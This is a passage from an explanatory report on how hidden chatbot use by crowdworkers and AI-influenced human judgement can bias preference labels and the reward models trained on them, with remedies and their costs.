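Paying people for fresh judgements avoids these problems only if they make the judgements themselves. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise texts. They estimated, using a text classifier and a log of keystrokes, that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

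Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, repeated the test in the summer of 2025 with a survey about drones and privacy. Based on signs such as pasted text and unusually long, polished answers, they flagged 83.7% of the 49 participants on Mechanical Turk and 8% of the 50 on Prolific, a site that researchers often use for surveys. With samples this small, sampling error alone allows roughly 71% to 91% on Mechanical Turk and 3% to 19% on Prolific. The researchers also could not confirm which answers came from a model. Self-reported AI use on Prolific is higher, at 34% of participants in a study cited by *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026).

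These studies all measured written answers, but a preference label is usually a click. An annotator can paste two answers into a chatbot and click on the one it picks, leaving no text for a detector to examine. The effect on a reward model could be large. Suppose people choose answers A and B equally often, chatbots always choose A, and annotators secretly submit a chatbot's choice for a third of the labels. Then A wins two-thirds of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln 2, or about 0.69, when the scores should be equal. In the earlier invented example, an error of that size moved a policy from even odds to 1024:1 in favour of A after ten rounds of selection. If only 8% of the labels came from chatbots, A would win 54% of the comparisons and the error would be 0.16.

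The example assumes the worst case, in which chatbots always agree with one another and always differ from people, and neither is always true. But it shows that the share of hidden AI labels matters a great deal, and current evidence suggests that this share depends heavily on where a developer recruits.

### People whose own judgement shifts

Annotators who don't use a chatbot at work may still have learned from one. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

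The researchers then trained an image classifier on those 5,000 answers. Its output was "more sad" 65% of the time, amplifying the bias it had learned. A new set of people did the task alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Next, they answered, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the classifier's gradually moved towards its bias, from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

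When people learned from other people's answers instead, the bias didn't grow. People also shifted less when the researchers told them that the AI's answers came from a person, so part of the influence seems to come from how people regard AI.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because human answers were noisy. If the labels are random except for a slight lean towards "sad", a classifier that has to pick one answer is right most often if it always picks "sad". The researchers confirmed this by training on random labels that leaned 3 points towards "sad", and the classifier called every group sad. With accurate labels and the same lean, the bias stayed at 3 points.

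A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss shouldn't exaggerate a slight preference by itself. If 53% of people prefer A to B, it learns a score gap of only 0.12, which reflects the near-even split. The exaggeration can return when a policy is trained to maximise the score, or when an AI labeller reports its choice without its confidence.

Glickman and Sharot showed people faces for half a second, so their experiment can't show that months of conversation with chatbots change what people value in an answer. They also didn't train a second classifier on the shifted answers, so they observed only one round of the feedback loop. People who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate, so AI influence isn't always harmful. But matters of taste have no true answer that could show whether a labeller has improved or merely come to agree with the AI.

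There is some evidence that chatbots influence people's language outside the laboratory. Xu and Malkin cite a study by Yakura and colleagues in which people had become more likely to use words that chatbots favour, such as "delve". This also makes AI text harder to detect. Researchers measure false alarms on pages from before 2022, when human writing looked less like AI writing than it does now. Visokay and colleagues allow for some change in the error rates after 2022.

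### Whether this has harmed a deployed reward model

Nobody has publicly shown that unnoticed AI output has made a deployed reward model worse. The 2025 failure of GPT-4o involved user ratings, and the preference leakage experiments trained small models on AI text that the researchers had deliberately generated. Outsiders couldn't trace such a fault without seeing a company's training data.

Researchers could test the effect of AI output directly on public data from Stack Overflow, which received about 1.3 million questions between 2023 and 2025. They could train one reward model on votes from that period and another on the same number of earlier votes about questions of similar subject and difficulty. They would then use each reward model to train a policy and ask supervised judges which policy's answers they prefer. If the newer votes gave a worse result, the cause could still be the loss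 of expert voters, so the researchers would also need to compare boards with many suspected AI answers against boards with few.

### What the remedies cost

Developers can use archives from before 2022, which contain almost no AI text. Visokay and colleagues ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 pages from that period, and it flagged two. Theoretical limits on the growth of errors across generations also depend on keeping such archives in the training mixture. But archives contain no judgements of what today's models produce, such as the results of an agent's day-long programming task, and no questions about software released since. They are also finite, and Wang and colleagues had already used every Stack Exchange pair they could collect. Developers have to check the dates of the votes as well as the answers, because people can vote in 2026 on an answer from 2015.

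Proof that a person wrote a text would let developers keep collecting new data. A site could verify that each account belongs to a real person, but that person could still paste in a chatbot's text. Recording keystrokes would give stronger evidence, and Xu and Malkin recommend it for surveys, but someone can still retype what a chatbot wrote. It also requires close monitoring of the kind that Meta's employees objected to. Sites that required either method would probably lose contributors who want to remain anonymous, and neither would work on text that people have already published.

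Supervised annotation, in which people work without access to chatbots, gives the best control over who makes a judgement. Weaker measures have mixed results. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged nobody in the group they asked not to use AI, but they flagged only four of 50 people without the request, so the difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste reduced the use of language models but also lowered the quality of the answers. Full supervision costs more and limits who can take part, so it loses much of the low cost and variety that made existing data attractive. It also can't undo the influence of chatbots on people before the session.
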